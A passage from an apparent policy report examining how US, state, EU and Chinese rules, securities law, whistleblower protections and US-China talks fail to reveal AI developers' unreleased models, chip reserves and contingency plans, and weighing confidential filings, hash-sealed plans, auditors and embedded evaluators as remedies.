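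A May draft of the executive order allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a model, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. The difference matters if a company uses a model internally before release. Suppose it finishes a model 60 days before sharing it with partners. A review covering the last 30 days would leave the government without access for the first 30, and a 14-day review would leave it without access for the first 46. A 90-day review could start before training ends. The review period would not begin at all for a model the company doesn't plan to release.

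The order also leaves out models whose main strength is in biology or AI research, because the classified test measures only cyber abilities. The order does not cover chip reserves, copies of weights or continuity plans. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of further gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

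Critics on the left and right doubt that the review is really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. Both point to OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request. Two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic's models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

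The critics are probably right about releases, but this pressure gives officials no information about a model that stays inside the company. It might even encourage a developer to keep a model internal for longer.

### State, European and Chinese rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives officials more information about what happens inside a company. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of internal use and the protection of unreleased weights. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

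This duty concerns the risk from a model, so a developer could use an unreleased model for a year and report only that it found the catastrophic risk low. It would not have to reveal how many chips the model used or whether a copy existed abroad. Developers may also remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain each type of removal and keep the full version for five years. An investigator with the power to demand documents could later compare the full version with the published one.

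New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Neither reporting requirement would expose a secret training run that caused no reportable incident.

The European Union ties its duties to its own market. Companies can sign its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, and a report on each of their most powerful models when it goes on the market. The Act itself can apply earlier, because a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model's training will pass 10^25 operations. But the Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a product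 or service for others or affect people's rights. A model that helps to build a commercial successor may or may not qualify for this exemption.

China's nearest equivalent also leaves out internal use. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for public services that could influence public opinion. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. DeepSeek could therefore use an unreleased model internally without filing anything under these measures, just as OpenAI could without asking the US government for a review. The Chinese government may still know about such a model, because officials can ask companies for information in other ways.

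Securities law protects investors, so it covers business risks that AI laws leave out. American companies that sell shares to the public must describe the main risks to their business, as Anthropic did in its prospectus. They don't have to reveal everything an investor might want to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, but an omission does if it makes something the company said misleading.

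Companies sometimes choose to disclose a reserve of chips. In November 2023, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the company had enough Nvidia chips to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. In this report's terms, that was openly announced advance preparation. Tencent had good reason to announce it because new American export controls had just made investors nervous.

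The table applies these rules to the invented company that bought two years' supply of chips for a secret training run.

| Rule | Would the company have to report the run? | To whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Federal agencies, if it volunteers |
| California's SB 53 | Only indirectly, if it is large enough and has assessed the catastrophic risk of using the model internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
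| EU AI Act | Probably not, unless it plans to put the model on the European market | The European Commission |
| American securities law | Only if silence would make another statement misleading | Investors |
| China's 2023 measures | Not unless it offers the model to the public | Chinese regulators |

The company could therefore hide the run from nearly everyone without being covert.

### Models that stay inside the company

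The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". The institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that in early 2026 the models available only to staff at top companies were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Some of the delay comes from ordinary work, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests and making it cheaper to run. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. But staff can use an unreleased model to speed up AI research in the meantime.

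The institute sees four problems. The government does not know what the models can do. A foreign state could steal a model and gain better cyber tools than American defenders have. An employee could misuse a model. An export restriction that names particular models does not stop foreign staff from using a newer one that officials haven't heard of. The institute also notes that the government has no view of Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, because the company has never released a model. California's revenue threshold would also exclude the company if it sells nothing.

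The proposed remedy is to require disclosure as soon as a model equals or exceeds the company's previous best on the classified test, whatever stage of development it has reached. This would stop a company from avoiding review by claiming that it did not intend to release that particular version. The America First Policy Institute offers three ways to do it:

1. Officials could interpret the existing voluntary review as covering undisclosed models.
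2. The president could require top companies to give agencies access to them.
3. Companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, on the abilities of their best undisclosed models and the computing power that runs them.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI had already tied a reporting duty to development, requiring companies to report large planned training runs and the location and size of very large computing clusters. Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office. The cluster reports would have been more useful than the current review for judging whether a chip reserve was too large for its stated purpose.

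The institute says companies train new models constantly, so a company that beat its own record every two weeks would have to disclose 26 models a year. The government would have to test them. The federal testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service says it is also unclear who will pay for parts of the existing order. A rule that applied only to substantial improvements would reduce the work.

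Storing sensitive details about several companies' models in federal systems would create an attractive target for hackers. The Congressional Research Service raises this risk even for the voluntary review. Monthly reports seem safer than direct access, because someone who stole test scores would not have the model.

Taking part in the review could expose a company's trade secrets, because it may face probing questions about how it built and trained its model. The order promises confidentiality, but a competitor could still benefit if an official later went to work for it. A rival could also learn something from test scores and totals of computing power, though less than from answers about training methods.

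Of the three options, regular reporting is the best first step for telling defensive planning from covert preparation. Inspectors could compare a company's reported total computing power with its chip deliveries and electricity use, and a deliberately false total would be strong evidence against the company. The institute's proposal would still not require developers to disclose chips in storage or plans for a shutdown.

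Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants mandatory incident reporting, with powers to investigate, and "greater visibility into internal deployments". Investigative powers matter because a company writing its own report decides what to leave out. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, already has some of these powers. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), its investigation of several AI companies is expected to compel documents and testimony from executives.

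### Employees who report

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its disclosures, and whistleblower laws protect some of them. SB 53 protects employees who report to the authorities that their company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally. But SB 53's protection covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A purchasing manager who noticed 10,000 undeclared chips would have to rely on California's general protection for employees who report violations of law, which might not apply because buying the chips might be legal.

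The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a wider range of workers, including contractors, but they too are protected only for reporting a breach. Someone who knows only that a reserve is oddly large may have useful evidence about its purpose but no legal protection for revealing it. Legislators could close this gap by protecting any employee who tells a regulator that a company's report is inaccurate.

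### Why honest developers stay silent

Economists' *unravelling* argument holds that honest companies should disclose even without a legal duty. Suppose companies can prove how large their chip reserves are, with no downside to themselves. The company with the smallest reserve does so to avoid suspicion. The silent companies now look worse on average, so the one with the next smallest reserve discloses too, and so on until only companies with something to hide are silent. The argument requires that disclosure have little downside and be easy to check, and contingency plans usually meet neither condition.

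A disclosed plan can reveal weaknesses. A developer that says it can serve customers for three months after an export ban also tells its rivals when those customers will start looking for another supplier. If it names the data centre that holds its backup, it helps anyone who wants to attack both the main site and the backup. HSF Kramer advises businesses that rely on AI to review their contingency plans in case they suddenly lose access to a model. It does not advise them to publish those plans, and few companies would want to.

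Disclosing a contingency plan can also prompt the restriction it prepares for. If a Chinese company announces that it holds a year's supply of a legal chip, American officials may ban the chip sooner, before larger stockpiles weaken the ban further. If an American developer publishes a plan to operate from Canada during a shutdown, officials would learn which restriction to write, even if the plan is purely for emergencies, and Congress may forbid moving model weights abroad.

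Disclosure would incriminate some companies. Gregory Allen of CSIS pointed out in his 2025 testimony to Congress that DeepSeek could not admit to using banned chips without confessing to an offence. We should expect a denial whether or not it used them, so a denial is very weak evidence that it didn't. The same applies to an American developer that sent weights abroad without a required licence. BIS reduces penalties for companies that report their own violations, but this helps an American exporter more than a foreign buyer that could lose access to American suppliers altogether.

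If 95% of covert developers and 90% of defensive ones say nothing about their reserves, silence has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06 and barely changes an estimate of whether a developer is covert. A reporting duty would raise that ratio, because honest developers would then mostly comply. To get honest answers, legislators would also have to limit how regulators could use the reports, because a company will disclose its backup plans more readily if regulators may not use them to design the next restriction.

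### What governments keep to themselves

The US government finished the framework for its voluntary review by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, wrote that by September a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the government to publish it, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to others. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

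Conner also found it unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company that refuses to show a model to British testers may be obeying the US government. The British government could not tell whether the company was complying or concealing something, because it cannot read the rule.

The government's arrangements with individual companies are also largely private. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) described further safety measures that officials and companies were developing in secret, while members of Congress criticised the strategy as "ad-hoc".

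The federal testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report to it informally. Supporters think this could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings, and outsiders cannot check whether it has done so unless the results are published.

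Some of this secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew every question in a test could train its model to pass, and a detailed description of dangerous abilities could help an attacker. Neither reason applies to the rules about who must report, what they must report and who reads it. Publishing those rules would also help foreign observers. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to chosen partners, it said the government had asked it to. If it had said nothing, a Chinese official could have mistaken a temporary security measure for a secret state project.

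### What Washington and Beijing tell each other

The US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry, cited in the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, while Xinhua used "artificial intelligence".

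The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the American side. He has said the aims are to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and warn each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

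These aims do not include telling each other about unreleased models or chip reserves. Like New York's reporting deadline, an incident channel would not reveal a secret project that had no incidents. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), suggests that the dialogue should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. That could be useful, but like the American review, it would miss systems that developers keep for themselves unless it was extended to cover them.

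The channel could carry advance notices as well as alerts. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. The United States and China could similarly notify each other before very large training runs. An unannounced large run would then be a clear reason to ask questions, although a notice would not show what a run was for.

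### Between publication and secrecy

A developer can let someone check its plans without publishing them.

| Arrangement | Criterion it helps to check | Whom one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing with a regulator | Who was told, and whether later statements match | The regulator, to keep the secret and to use it fairly |
| Sealed and dated plan | A written trigger, and its timing | Nobody for the date; the company for the plan being the real one |
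| Outside auditor | Scale, reversibility and ownership | The auditor, whom the company usually pays |
| Embedded evaluator | What models and chips do while the feared event has not happened | The evaluator, and the company for showing everything |

*Confidential filing* suits information that would help an attacker, such as where a backup is. California already receives developers' summaries of internal risk this way. A developer could file its continuity plan and the size of its reserve with the same office. If the plan covered three months and the reserve would last two years, the regulator could ask why. A developer that fears its own government has less reason to file honestly, and a foreign government would learn nothing unless the regulator shared its conclusions.

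*A sealed plan* can prove when a company wrote a document without revealing its contents. It uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the document and that changes completely if a single letter changes.

1. The company writes its plan, including the trigger, and adds a long random number so that outsiders cannot test guesses about the contents.
2. It calculates the hash and publishes it on a known date.
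3. When the company acts on the plan, it releases the document and the random number.
4. Anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the plan has not changed since that date.

Sealing a contingency plan in advance would prevent a developer from inventing a trigger after it had acted. But a developer could still seal ten plans with different triggers and open only the most convenient one. Requiring developers to eventually open every plan they seal would make this harder. They should also leave a copy of each plan with a court or an independent trustee, because otherwise they could refuse to open an embarrassing one. Even if a developer seals its plans honestly, outsiders can't tell from the seal whether it followed them.

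Outside auditors can inspect warehouses, contracts and electricity bills. On 29 September 2026, six large American technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that includes third-party audits and review by a committee of each company's board. Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

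These auditors will check whether safety controls work, such as whether a company can stop its models from breaking into computer systems. The announced terms do not mention chip reserves or shutdown plans. The companies could add them at little extra cost, since an auditor already on site can count the boxes of reserve chips and ask who is allowed to open them. But Baker Botts points out that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and an auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee may hesitate to report a problem. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and billing the company.

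*Embedded evaluators* work inside a developer for a longer period. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting third-party embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see an unreleased model long before a 30-day review began, and might notice researchers using a model the company had described as in storage. This would partly close the gap that the America First Policy Institute describes, without giving the government the model.

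How much evaluators can tell outsiders will depend on their contracts. An evaluator who has signed a broad confidentiality agreement and then sees a secret training run cannot reassure or warn anyone. The agreement should let evaluators report to a named authority if the company blocks their access or makes a false statement, and it should forbid the company to dismiss them for reporting. Evaluators, like inspectors, could also miss a second computing cluster held under another company's name.

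Beijing has little reason to rely on an American evaluator that an American developer selected, and Washington would have the same doubt about a Chinese evaluator at Moonshot. Sealed plans need the least trust, because a Chinese official can check an American developer's hash as easily as an American official can. To check the size and use of a reserve, each government would probably want to choose at least one inspector on the team, and it would have to accept the other side's inspector in return.
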